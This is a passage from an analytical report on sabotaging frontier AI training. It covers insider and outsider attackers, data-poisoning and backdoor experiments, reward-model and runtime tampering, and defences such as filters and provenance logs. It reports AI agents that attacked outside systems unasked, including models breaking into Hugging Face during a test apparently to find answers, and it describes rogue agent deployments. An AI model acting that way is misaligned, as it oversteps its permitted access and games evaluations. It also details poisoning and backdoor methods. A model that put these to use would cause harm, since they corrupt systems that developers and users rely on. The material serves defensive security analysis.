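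States may want to slow a rival's progress, weaken its military systems or influence what its citizens read. They could attempt all eight attacks at Larkfield, including the internal ones if they recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne also note that a state faces diplomatic damage and retaliation if it is caught, and that it may not want to use its limited stock of undisclosed software flaws on a minor target. Attack Surface AI puts the security of frontier companies at roughly RAND's third level, which it describes as designed to disrupt criminal groups and insiders but not states. If that is correct, fear of exposure may protect a company from a state more than the company's own defences do. That fear offers less protection against anonymous poisoning of public data, which is harder to attribute.

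Employees may act for a foreign intelligence service, out of ideology or because of a grievance. CISA says that many insiders want to "get even" over a lack of recognition, such as a missed promotion or bonus. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern, alleging that the intern was unhappy with how the company allocated resources and tampered with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024. ByteDance sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. It said that the tampering had interfered with a research project but had not affected its official projects or other business. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that companies in China rarely sue interns or seek so much from them.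 If the allegations are true, this was a direct, internal attack that disrupted training, and it required neither a foreign sponsor nor a senior position.

The law deters some of this sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne write that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether it covers an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model.

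Executives at a company with a very powerful model might have a different motive, which is to make the model serve them personally. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to catch them. A junior researcher has fewer of these advantages but works directly with the data and weights, often under less scrutiny. Personnel controls designed for the researcher may not work on an executive who supervises the people applying them.

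Suppliers have less reason to attack on their own account, since they could lose their customers if discovered. The greater worry is that someone else could attack through them. A state could pressure a supplier, or one of its workers could take a bribe. The poisoned batch would then come from the supplier, but the motive would be a state's or an individual's.

Criminals are also on Hershkovitz's list. Banerjee and Aarne describe one scheme that might make them money, in which an attacker poisons a model that investment funds use, so that it favours certain shares, and buys those shares in advance. They doubt it would be worth the trouble, because the attacker could not predict how much the model would influence real trades and regulators look for unusual market activity.

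Terrorist groups may want to spread an ideology or damage military systems. Banerjee and Aarne rate them as moderately likely to try but less likely than states to succeed, and expect them to rely on crude poisoning of public datasets. They add that better AI tools could make these groups more skilled. Their threat model does not include disruption. A group that cannot poison a model may still be able to damage a power line, so a threat model that includes disruption should give terrorists more weight than theirs does.

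Activists may want to slow AI development or protest against companies that train on their work. They can publish poisoned material with few resources and, unlike most saboteurs, may want publicity. Announcing a campaign warns the developer but can also attract more participants.

These attackers can work together. Forethought treats an outsider, an employee and a misaligned AI system as possible partners in the same attack, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* considers outside attackers only where they collude with insiders. Larkfield would do better to label each participant's action than the whole plot, because a defence that stops one action may stop the plot.

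### AI agents as insiders

Larkfield gives its agents access to write and test training code, so they fit the definition of an internal attacker if they turn against the company. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues for treating models this way in government agencies. It says that insider risk requires authorised access and harmful action, and that both are possible for an AI model. But most of the American rules it examines refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI. By contrast, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to protect against insider threats that include sabotage by models.

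CISA has also updated its insider threat guide. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. A person using AI as a tool is a different problem from an AI agent with its own access.

The difference affects whom Larkfield should look for. If an engineer instructs an agent to corrupt a dataset, the engineer is the attacker. If an outsider manipulates the agent through a web page it reads, the case resembles a stolen password, because the outsider is using access that Larkfield gave to someone else. The agent is the attacker only when it pursues a harmful aim by itself, whether that aim arose by accident or somebody trained it in.

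Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their time could not yet scheme for an attacker. They also thought that models probably lacked the abilities to tamper with a successor's training for reasons of their own. Reports from July and August 2026 weaken the second judgement where it concerns ability, because they describe models attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Understanding AI describes how OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, apparently to find the answers. Anthropic then disclosed three earlier incidents in which its models had attacked other organisations' systems, and Meta reported a similar attack by one of its own models.

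The reports are weaker evidence about models scheming for a sponsor. In the OpenAI case, the models seem to have been trying to do well on the test. As Understanding AI describes the incidents, none involved a model that served an outside attacker or tried to change its successor's values. The agents at OpenAI did crash a server that supported training, and staff had to repair it before work could resume. The crash was apparently a side effect, so it falls outside the definition of sabotage.

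An earlier assessment also found more capability than Banerjee and Aarne's judgement suggests. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected their potential robustness to increase substantially within months. It also acknowledged that companies could leave the exercise without public notice and redact information, so the published findings may omit unfavourable evidence.

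Many of the models in the summer incidents were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Understanding AI expects the public versions to refuse such attacks. This is less reassuring for developers than for customers because, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out, people inside frontier companies may use versions without the normal safety filters, and those versions are closest to the next training run.

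Larkfield should therefore plan for agents that can carry out an attack without instructions, and treat an agent's loyalty to an outside party as possible but unproven. An agent inside one company can also be an external attacker to another, as OpenAI's agents were to Hugging Face. If an agent altered a dataset on Hugging Face, every developer that downloaded it would face an indirect attack, even if none of them had ever used the agent.

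### Degrees of access

The main objection to the internal and external labels is that access comes in degrees. Bishop and colleagues compare five published definitions of an insider and find that they disagree. One requires control of certain machines or their security keys, another requires only a position inside the security perimeter, and a third includes people who merely know about an organisation's systems. Bishop and colleagues conclude that attackers have "varying degrees and types of access", and that defences should be based on that access instead of the label.

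Larkfield's staff all count as internal, but they differ in how much damage they could do and how well they could hide it. A site technician can disconnect machines but cannot read the training code. A post-training researcher can change the data but has never visited the site. An infrastructure engineer may be able to change the code, the checkpoints and the logs that would reveal those changes, and so could do far more damage than the other two and hide it better.

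The label can also become out of date. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an employee leaves her job on a day when the system administrator is ill, and nobody closes her account. The company now considers her an outsider, but she still has her old access. Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2009) had already argued that a model with only an inside and an outside tends to miss social engineering, in which an outsider deceives an employee into helping.

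The eight combinations are therefore a poor measure of risk, but they are still useful as a checklist. A security team that starts with the most powerful accounts will think carefully about the infrastructure engineers, but may never consider the purchasing manager or the power line. Going through all eight combinations makes such omissions less likely. Bishop and colleagues accept dividing the range of access into insiders and outsiders where people find it helpful, provided they remember that the dividing line depends on the circumstances.

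To decide what to protect first, Larkfield can use the method Bishop and colleagues propose. It would rank its resources by value, find out who can reach the most valuable ones, and only then ask which of those with access might want to cause harm. The infrastructure engineers would be near the top of the access list, and so would the coding agents if the humans who approve their changes have stopped reading them.

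## Poisoning a model through its training data

*Data poisoning* is model poisoning carried out through the training data. The attacker adds or alters examples, and the developer then trains the model on them. A stranger with a website has far less access to Larkfield than its infrastructure engineers do, but Larkfield's crawler may still collect what he publishes.

Experiments now show fairly clearly that a small amount of text can plant a simple backdoor. There is much weaker evidence on whether an outsider could get that text into a frontier company's training data, or use it to plant something as sophisticated as a secret loyalty.

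### How text becomes behaviour

Suppose a few hundred pre-training documents contain a strange phrase followed by nonsense. Each time the model trains on one of them, the update makes it slightly more likely to produce nonsense after that phrase. Ordinary documents never contain the phrase, so little in the rest of training reverses these updates, and they add up.

The loss curve barely moves, for a simple arithmetical reason. If poisoned text makes up a share *p* of the corpus, then:

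average loss = (1 − *p*) × loss on clean text + *p* × loss on poisoned text

When *p* is a few parts per million, the second term is too small to see on a chart. The first term doesn't have to get worse, because the trigger distinguishes the two cases, so the model can learn both.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models looked safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to write an unrealistic amount of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion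 and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing.

The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each one began with a snippet of ordinary writing, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team also trained the two smallest model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. Training every combination three times produced 72 models.

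The team then gave the models 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the writing was noticeably degraded. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, so the poisoned share of the corpus was:

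| Model | Training text | Poisoned text | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 420,000 tokens | 0.0035%, or one token in about 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 420,000 tokens | 0.00016%, or one token in about 620,000 |

The attack worked equally well even though the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22. Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share matters a great deal at frontier scale. Suppose Larkfield trains on 20 trillion tokens. An attacker would need about 417,000 poisoned documents if the share had to stay at 0.0035%, but still only 250 if the number is what counts.

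Souly and colleagues suggest that one reason size did not protect the larger models is that they learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. Training models of the same size on half or double the usual amount of text made little difference, which suggests that dilution was weak in any case.

The team found the same pattern when it resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it another behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Poisoning early or late in pre-training made little difference when the researchers held the step size constant. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn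 the behaviour. An outside attacker cannot control the batches, but if the developer shuffles its data, the poisoned examples will be spread across them anyway.

### What the experiment leaves open

The number of samples needed to poison a model stayed constant across a 22-fold range of model sizes. This is good evidence of a trend, but the trend could change somewhere between 13 billion parameters and the size of frontier models. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size, which the experiment does not establish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier systems, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data.

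Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because they could measure it during pre-training. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests cannot be measured at that stage, because a base model has not yet learned to refuse them. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

They also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a simplified test, they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. This test favoured the defender because the researchers chose training examples that targeted the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples so well.

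Accounts of earlier experiments differ on which effects of poisoning survive post-training. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that poisoning 0.01% to 0.1% of pre-training data can produce jailbreaking, leaks of private context and gibberish, all of which survive. Souly and colleagues, apparently describing the same work, report that gibberish backdoors persisted but jailbreaking ones mostly did not.

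A more demanding test followed in October 2026. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean post-training data to turn each model into an agent that works through a computer's command line. The planted behaviour was to download a program from the attacker's server and run it when the trigger appeared.

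The backdoor survived every stage of post-training. One version used a common type of file path as its trigger, so the target's own machines would supply it without the attacker's help. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. Using a rare string of characters as the trigger worked much less well, reaching 10.5% on the largest model.

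Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look stronger than measuring a single attempt would. If all requests were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. Hu and colleagues justify their measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent with millions of users, though every extra attempt also gives someone a chance to notice the attack.

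The poisoned models were otherwise hard to tell apart from clean ones. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. The backdoor was also mostly dormant at that stage and emerged only once the model had learned to follow instructions. A developer who tested the base model thoroughly but later versions less carefully could have missed it.

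Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with model size, but they trained all three models on the same amount of text. Larger models are normally trained on more, so this result cannot show whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. At the lowest rate they tested, one token in 200,000, the largest model still ran the command on some requests. That rate meant about 500,000 poisoned tokens in their corpus. At Larkfield, the equivalent would be the same 500,000 tokens if the number matters, or 100 million if the share matters.

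The two studies' findings on post-training are compatible, because Souly and colleagues trained directly against the planted behaviour, whereas Hu and colleagues taught general skills and safety without targeting it. Together they suggest that post-training removes a backdoor when the training happens to address the bad behaviour, and may otherwise leave the backdoor in place.

### Getting the documents into the corpus

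Both experiments started with the poison already in the training data. A real outsider has to get it there.

The first influential work on this question dates from 2023, when Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning web-scale datasets was practical. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it would cost about $60 to poison 0.01% (some 40,000 images) of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images. The collection lists web addresses rather than storing the images, so anyone who buys a lapsed address can change what later users download.

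More recent work looks at website comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text injected this way has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final corpus. The number of pages an attacker must try is therefore:

pages to poison = poisoned documents needed ÷ chance that each one gets through

For 250 documents, that comes to about 192,000 pages. The study allows for a lower chance of success and gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which it describes as feasible with automated commenting. It also found that the injected text did not cause the quality filters to rate pages lower.

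That estimate is for public datasets, whose builders publish their methods. A company's private filters may let through more or less. The calculation also treats a comment on someone else's page as equal to a whole poisoned document. The documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them gibberish, and a comment like that would stand out to moderators on a moderated website.

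Banerjee and Aarne cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, as proof that such attacks already happen. They say Pliny the Liberator, the researcher whose jailbreaks also ended up in Grok 4, placed malicious text in public GitHub repositories that DeepSeek used for training, which let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. If the account is right, one person deliberately poisoned a leading model without inside access.

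The evidence is weaker than their wording suggests. Their source is a write-up co-written by Pliny, who had a strong reason to want the story to be true. A jailbreak that works on the finished model may not work because of the training data, since jailbreaks often succeed on models that never saw them in training. Settling the question would require finding the text in DeepSeek's corpus and, ideally, comparing R1 with a model trained without it. Until then, the claim is plausible but should have little influence on a threat model.

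Some activists are openly trying to poison models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign launched in January 2026 whose organisers "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The campaign gives website owners links to poisoned data to hide in their pages for crawlers to find. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Landymore notes that developers may be able to filter out the material.

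These campaigners can take little encouragement from the 250-document result. A backdoor can rely on a trigger that appears nowhere else, but buggy code has to compete with a vast amount of working code that trains the model the opposite way. The poisoned share of the corpus probably matters much more for this kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites recent work whose mathematical models of training represent data quality as the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Because the campaign is open, Larkfield can also collect the poison from the same links and use it to train a filter.

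By August 2026, poisoning had become something of a protest movement, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group about poisoning had gained 46,000 followers since January. Such groups once got the AI search summary of DuckDuckGo, a search engine, to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The prank shows that false posts can mislead a product within days. It is poor evidence that anyone has changed a trained model, because a search summary usually draws on pages it retrieves when someone asks a question.

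### Post-training data

Post-training uses far less data than pre-training, and an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack succeeded, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German when triggered. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made that backdoor work more than 80% of the time at all three dataset sizes they tried.

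Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to these results and found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the dataset. With natural logarithms, this function rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 as *n* goes from 1,000 to 100,000. They caution against extrapolating far beyond the range they tested, because other formulas could fit the same data.

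Training settings made more difference than the amount of clean data. Dividing GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The order also mattered. When all the poisoned data came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the Llama backdoor's success to nearly zero. A dishonest supplier would therefore do better if the developer used its data near the end or, as developers often do, mixed it with the rest.

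Post-training has several stages, and an attacker may reach more than one. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) presents a threat model with a separate attack at each stage. It cites earlier experiments in which researchers planted backdoors by poisoning preference data, the human or automatic judgements about which of two answers is better. A team that checks only its example answers would miss poisoned preference data.

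Access is the main obstacle, because most post-training data is private. Souly and colleagues note that attackers might infiltrate outside contractors, and that the practicality of this has been studied much less than that of web poisoning. It seems to deserve study, because one worker at a data contractor could write 90 examples in a few days.

Attackers can also poison the datasets and checkpoints that developers download. Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warned in November 2026 that these can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Checking the supplier's training data does not rule out a poisoned checkpoint, because an attacker can also edit the weights directly. Microsoft researchers did this in work covered by Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

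### Why an outsider may still fail

An outsider's poisoning attempt has to get through six steps. The crawler has to find the text, and the filters and the data team both have to keep it. The model has to learn the intended behavior from it, post-training has to leave that behavior in place, and testers have to miss it. If each step had a 70% chance of going the attacker's way, and the steps were independent, the attack would succeed about 12% of the time. The real chances are unknown, but for a single web page the first few are clearly far lower than 70%.

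The outsider also gets little feedback. He cannot see which of his pages entered the corpus, and he may wait many months for a model's release before learning whether the attack worked. If it didn't, he won't know which step failed. A researcher in a laboratory, by contrast, can adjust the poison and try again the next week.

These problems are greatest for an attacker who wants a specific model to do a specific thing. An attacker willing to poison any leading model has better odds, because several developers take training data from the same public archive. A state can also keep trying for years.

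Banerjee and Aarne doubt that an outsider could plant a secret loyalty. The poisoned models described so far learned a fixed response to a cue, which a few hundred repetitions of the same pattern can teach. A secret loyalty has no single pattern to repeat, which supports their doubt.

One of Hu and colleagues' findings weakens this doubt a little. Their most effective poison was a set of ordinary-looking technical documents stating as fact that a certain situation called for a certain command. The documents contained no conversations for the model to imitate, yet the finished agents acted on the false belief in settings the documents never described. Planting a false belief is still far simpler than planting a lasting allegiance, but the finding shows that poisoned text can do more than train an automatic response.

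Forethought worries more about insiders, because someone with access to a half-trained model might be able to design harmless-looking data that pushes it in a chosen direction, which no outsider could do without the weights. Forethought also thinks that today's audits would probably catch a secret loyalty, and that the danger becomes catastrophic only when models can do AI research as well as human experts.

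### Filters and their limits

Besides screening web data for quality, a developer can filter it for signs of poisoning, such as strings of random characters or many near-copies of the same unusual claim.

An imperfect filter can still help. In the 250-document experiment, poisoning succeeded with 250 documents and failed with 100, so a filter that removed 60% of a 250-document attack would probably have stopped it. An attacker could compensate by publishing more text, but that would make the attack easier to notice. The experiment's 420,000 poisoned tokens are nearly 50% more than Banerjee and Aarne assumed in their filter calculation, so an outsider would have to publish correspondingly more than they estimated.

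A filter can be useful even if it raises many false alarms, because a developer can discard the flagged documents without reading them. Suppose Larkfield's 20 trillion tokens come from 20 billion documents, and a filter wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. It would flag 20 million clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. No team could read them all to find out whether an attack had taken place, but Larkfield could discard them and lose only 0.1% of its corpus. The loss would matter more if the flagged text were the rare technical material that makes the model good at its job.

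Poison that looks normal is a more serious problem. Gibberish and documents laid out like a chatbot conversation are easy to spot, but the technical documents that Hu and colleagues used are neither. To catch them, a filter would have to detect that a plausible statement about how computers behave is false, or that it would be dangerous for an agent to believe it.

An attacker who can test text against the filter will eventually find something that passes. Forethought therefore suggests limiting who knows how the filtering works. This secrecy is useful but fragile, since the people who build and maintain the filter have to know how it works. It also makes outside review harder.

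*Be Kind, Rewrite*, a 2026 paper, proposes rewriting training text into a benign form before the model trains on it. Rewording should break up a trigger that depends on an exact string, but it may do less against a false statement in plain prose, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning. Larkfield would also have to pay to have another model rewrite its corpus, and trust that nobody had poisoned that model.

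Poisoned data that gets past the filters influences the model's weights, and scanning the weights for backdoors also has limits. Microsoft's scanner, for instance, works best on triggers that always produce the same output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

### Knowing where the data came from

A provenance record states where each piece of training data came from, when the developer obtained it and what happened to it afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable provenance records alongside filters. If Larkfield learns that a supplier is dishonest, it can use these records to find every file from that supplier and every training run that used one.

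The records also help after an attack has succeeded. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which takes harmful code written by a model and looks for the training examples that taught the model to write it. The tool summarises the unsafe behaviour, searches the training data for code with the same logic, and has a language model judge the 500 closest matches. In tests on more than a million Python files, it missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost roughly a third of a dollar.

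CodeTracer starts from a bad output, so it cannot find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. It also needs the training data, so a developer that deleted its corpus to save space could not use it. The researchers tested it on three unsafe coding patterns in fine-tuning data, with a pool of up to eight million clean files. A pre-training corpus of 20 billion documents is about 2,500 times larger. A covert political loyalty would also be much harder to summarise than a disabled security check.

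An accurate provenance record can show that a file came from a well-known code repository, but not whether the person who wrote it was honest. A trusted source can also change hands, for example when its web address lapses and someone else registers it. To guard against this, a developer can store a fingerprint of each file when it first checks it. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. The developer then rejects any later download that doesn't match. This also rejects innocent updates, so someone has to check the updates again.

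An insider might alter the records themselves. A tamper-evident log makes this visible by linking its entries together:

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint + new record)

The hash is the calculation that produces the fingerprint. The log doesn't prevent anyone from changing or removing an old record, but it shows that tampering occurred because every later fingerprint stops matching. If Larkfield gave the latest fingerprint to an outside party each day, even an administrator who rewrote the whole log could not make it match the outside copy.

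At about four bytes a token, Larkfield's corpus would fill 80 terabytes, which would cost very little to store compared with a $432 million training run. Making the log complete is harder, because an engineer who controls the software that feeds data to the chips could slip in examples that never appear in it. To prevent this, the software must record a fingerprint of every batch as training uses it, and no single person should be able to change that software.

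Data that models generate during training needs extra care, because it has no outside source to check. Forethought suggests using it only when the developer has tracked and vetted its origin. For Larkfield, that would mean recording the model, version and instructions that produced each example. Otherwise an agent could add poisoned examples to the next training set, and the log would list them as routine synthetic data.

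A complete log of what went into training lets auditors search everything that shaped the model and rule out hidden additions, but the logged material can still contain poison. Forethought considers the defender's position much weaker without such tracking. It thinks companies will more likely than not have tracking in place before the risk becomes catastrophic, largely because AI will speed up the engineering. That forecast comes from a rough research note and assumes that companies will choose to put in the effort.

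Forethought suspects that frontier companies lack an even more basic protection, a reliable way to stop someone from swapping a deployed model for an altered one. An insider who can make that swap doesn't need to poison the training data.

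## Poisoning a model through code, weights and training machinery

Someone who poisons web pages cannot control whether the text reaches the model or what the model learns from it. An attacker who can change the training software or replace the weights it produces avoids most of that uncertainty. Data filters can't catch the change because it isn't in the data. The attacker can also choose when to act and can often watch the effect and adjust.

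This control requires access that a stranger with a website doesn't have.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | What the attacker then controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Permission to edit the code or a library it uses | How the model learns from each example, and when |
| Gradients | The same, or a software extension that runs on the cluster | The size and direction of the updates |
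| Reward model or grader | Permission to edit the post-training system | Which behaviour training reinforces |
| Finished weights | Access to model storage or the release system, and a substitute model | The whole model |
| System prompt | Access to the settings of the released product | The standing instructions in every conversation |
| Document defining intended behaviour | Permission to edit the copy used in training | The standard for writing and grading training examples |

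Most of these attacks are direct, since they alter Larkfield's own files or machines. A malicious update to an outside library is the exception.

### Changing what the software does

An attacker who changes how the software computes the loss, the gradients or the weight updates changes what the model learns, even if every training example is clean. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed in 2021 that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing the code that computes the loss, without altering the dataset.

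*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examines the next layer down, the runtime, which is the software that carries out a model's calculations on the chips. Runtimes accept extensions written by outsiders because no single supplier can support every type of chip. These extensions work directly on the numbers in memory because copying those numbers to a protected area first would slow training. A malicious extension may therefore be able to read and change gradients and weights during training without changing the developer's code.

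How much it can access depends on the software. Rahaman and colleagues found the widest access in ONNX Runtime, a Microsoft product. PyTorch, one of the frameworks Anthropic lists, is more restrictive and exposes gradients only at documented points where other code can attach.

One of their experiments combined a malicious extension with poisoned data. An outside accomplice put a single poisoned image, carrying a hidden mark, into the training set. The extension recognised the mark and greatly increased that image's influence on training. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, the backdoor worked on 97.2% of images with the trigger, compared with 0.3% without the extension. Two data filters missed the single poisoned image, although they caught at least 98% of poisoned images when these made up 5% of the dataset. The number of poisoned examples an outsider needs is therefore a poor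 guide to safety if someone has also tampered with the software.

In another experiment, the extension changed the labels of one group of images while they were in memory. The trained models then put at least 95% of that group into the class the attacker had chosen, and their accuracy on other images barely changed. An auditor who checked the stored dataset would have found every label correct. Even a log of every batch used in training would not show a change made after the batch was recorded.

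Attackers have already slipped malicious code into widely used software. Rahaman and colleagues cite the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, and a compromised release of LiteLLM, a library for working with language models. The LiteLLM release stole login credentials. This is good evidence that attackers can reach AI developers through their libraries, but it doesn't show that anyone has sabotaged training this way.

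### A model that is slightly worse

Rahaman and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could make a model worse without anyone suspecting sabotage. Their attacker can change the training code, perhaps as a trusted engineer or through a compromised library, but cannot see the training data, the model's design or its test results. The altered code adds random noise to the gradients late in training. By then the model has learned most of what it will learn and the genuine gradients are small, so the noise dominates the updates. The weights drift around a good solution instead of settling into it.

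They tried this on three image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-16) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). They ran each of the nine combinations with three random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the random choices in training. The table gives the accuracy lost in percentage points, with the standard deviation across clean runs in brackets.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
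|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.1) | 2.5 (0.1) |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.8 (0.1) | 2.3 (0.3) | 2.9 (0.4) |
| ImageNet | 0.8 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.5) | 1.5 (0.4) |

The average loss was 1.4 points. Rahaman and colleagues had aimed for a loss of one to three points, and five of the nine combinations fell in that range.

In seven of the nine combinations, their figures show a loss of at least three times the standard deviation between clean runs, which mostly contradicts their claim that the damage lies within natural variation. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation, but a team that had trained several clean copies of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 would have had good reason to suspect a copy that scored 2.5 points lower.

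Their stronger argument is that a team without a clean run for comparison can easily blame a mediocre result on poor settings or bad luck. Someone training a small classifier can afford a clean run, but Larkfield would have to spend another $432 million on one.

The measured losses are weak evidence of how much performance a frontier model would lose. ResNet-50 has about 23 million parameters, whereas frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Training the CIFAR classifiers also took 120 or 200 passes through the data, while language model pre-training typically uses most of its text only once or a few times. Large language models also usually train with a different update rule that rescales each gradient according to its recent history, which could weaken or amplify the noise.

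The experiment doesn't settle whether larger models resist the attack better, either. Rahaman and colleagues think larger models do, because the damage is spread over more weights. But ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than the smaller ResNet-18 on two of the three datasets. The two models also faced attacks of different strengths, and on every dataset the one that faced the stronger attack lost more accuracy.

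The attack might be easier to spot in a frontier run. Engineers on large runs commonly chart the overall size of the gradients, because a sudden rise can be an early sign of trouble. The injected noise was many times larger than the gradients it was added to late in training, so it should appear as a jump on the chart. This check fails if the saboteur can also edit the code that produces the chart.

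Corrupted gradients could probably weaken a large language model without crashing the run, since such models also learn through repeated small corrections. No one has tested whether an attacker could do enough damage to matter at that scale and still escape notice.

Recovery would at least cost less than after poisoning from the first day, because the noise began between 53% and 87% of the way through training. At Larkfield, that would be between about day 48 and day 78. Engineers with a clean checkpoint from just before the attack would have to repeat 12 to 42 days of training, at a cost of roughly $56 million to $203 million.

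### Rewarding the wrong behaviour

In post-training, developers often score the main model's outputs with a *reward model*, a separate model trained on people's choices between answers. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An attacker who controls the scores can teach the main model almost any behaviour it is able to produce, without writing any examples of it.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) examines a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 that other researchers had poisoned in this way. Those researchers reversed some of the human preferences so that the reward model favoured harmful answers when a trigger word was present. Reinforcement learning passed the preference on to the language model. The model refused a request for help with robbing a bank, but agreed enthusiastically when the trigger word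 followed the request.

According to Reese and colleagues, for models of up to 13 billion parameters, this kind of attack needs about 5% of the preference data to be mislabeled. That is a large share for a dishonest contractor to supply unnoticed. Someone who can edit the reward model doesn't have to mislabel any data. Larkfield might also guard its reward model less carefully than its main model, because it never releases the reward model to customers.

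Automatic graders are vulnerable too. Suppose Larkfield rewards its coding model when a program passes a set of tests, and an employee removes the tests that check for security flaws. The model will learn to write programs that work but are insecure, and the edit may look like an ordinary attempt to speed up the grader.

Larkfield can check for this by keeping a fixed set of answers with known correct scores and regrading them before each stage of training. This would reveal a missing security test at once. It would not reveal a reward model that gives wrong scores only to answers containing a trigger, unless one of the answers in the set contained that trigger.

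### Swapping the finished parts

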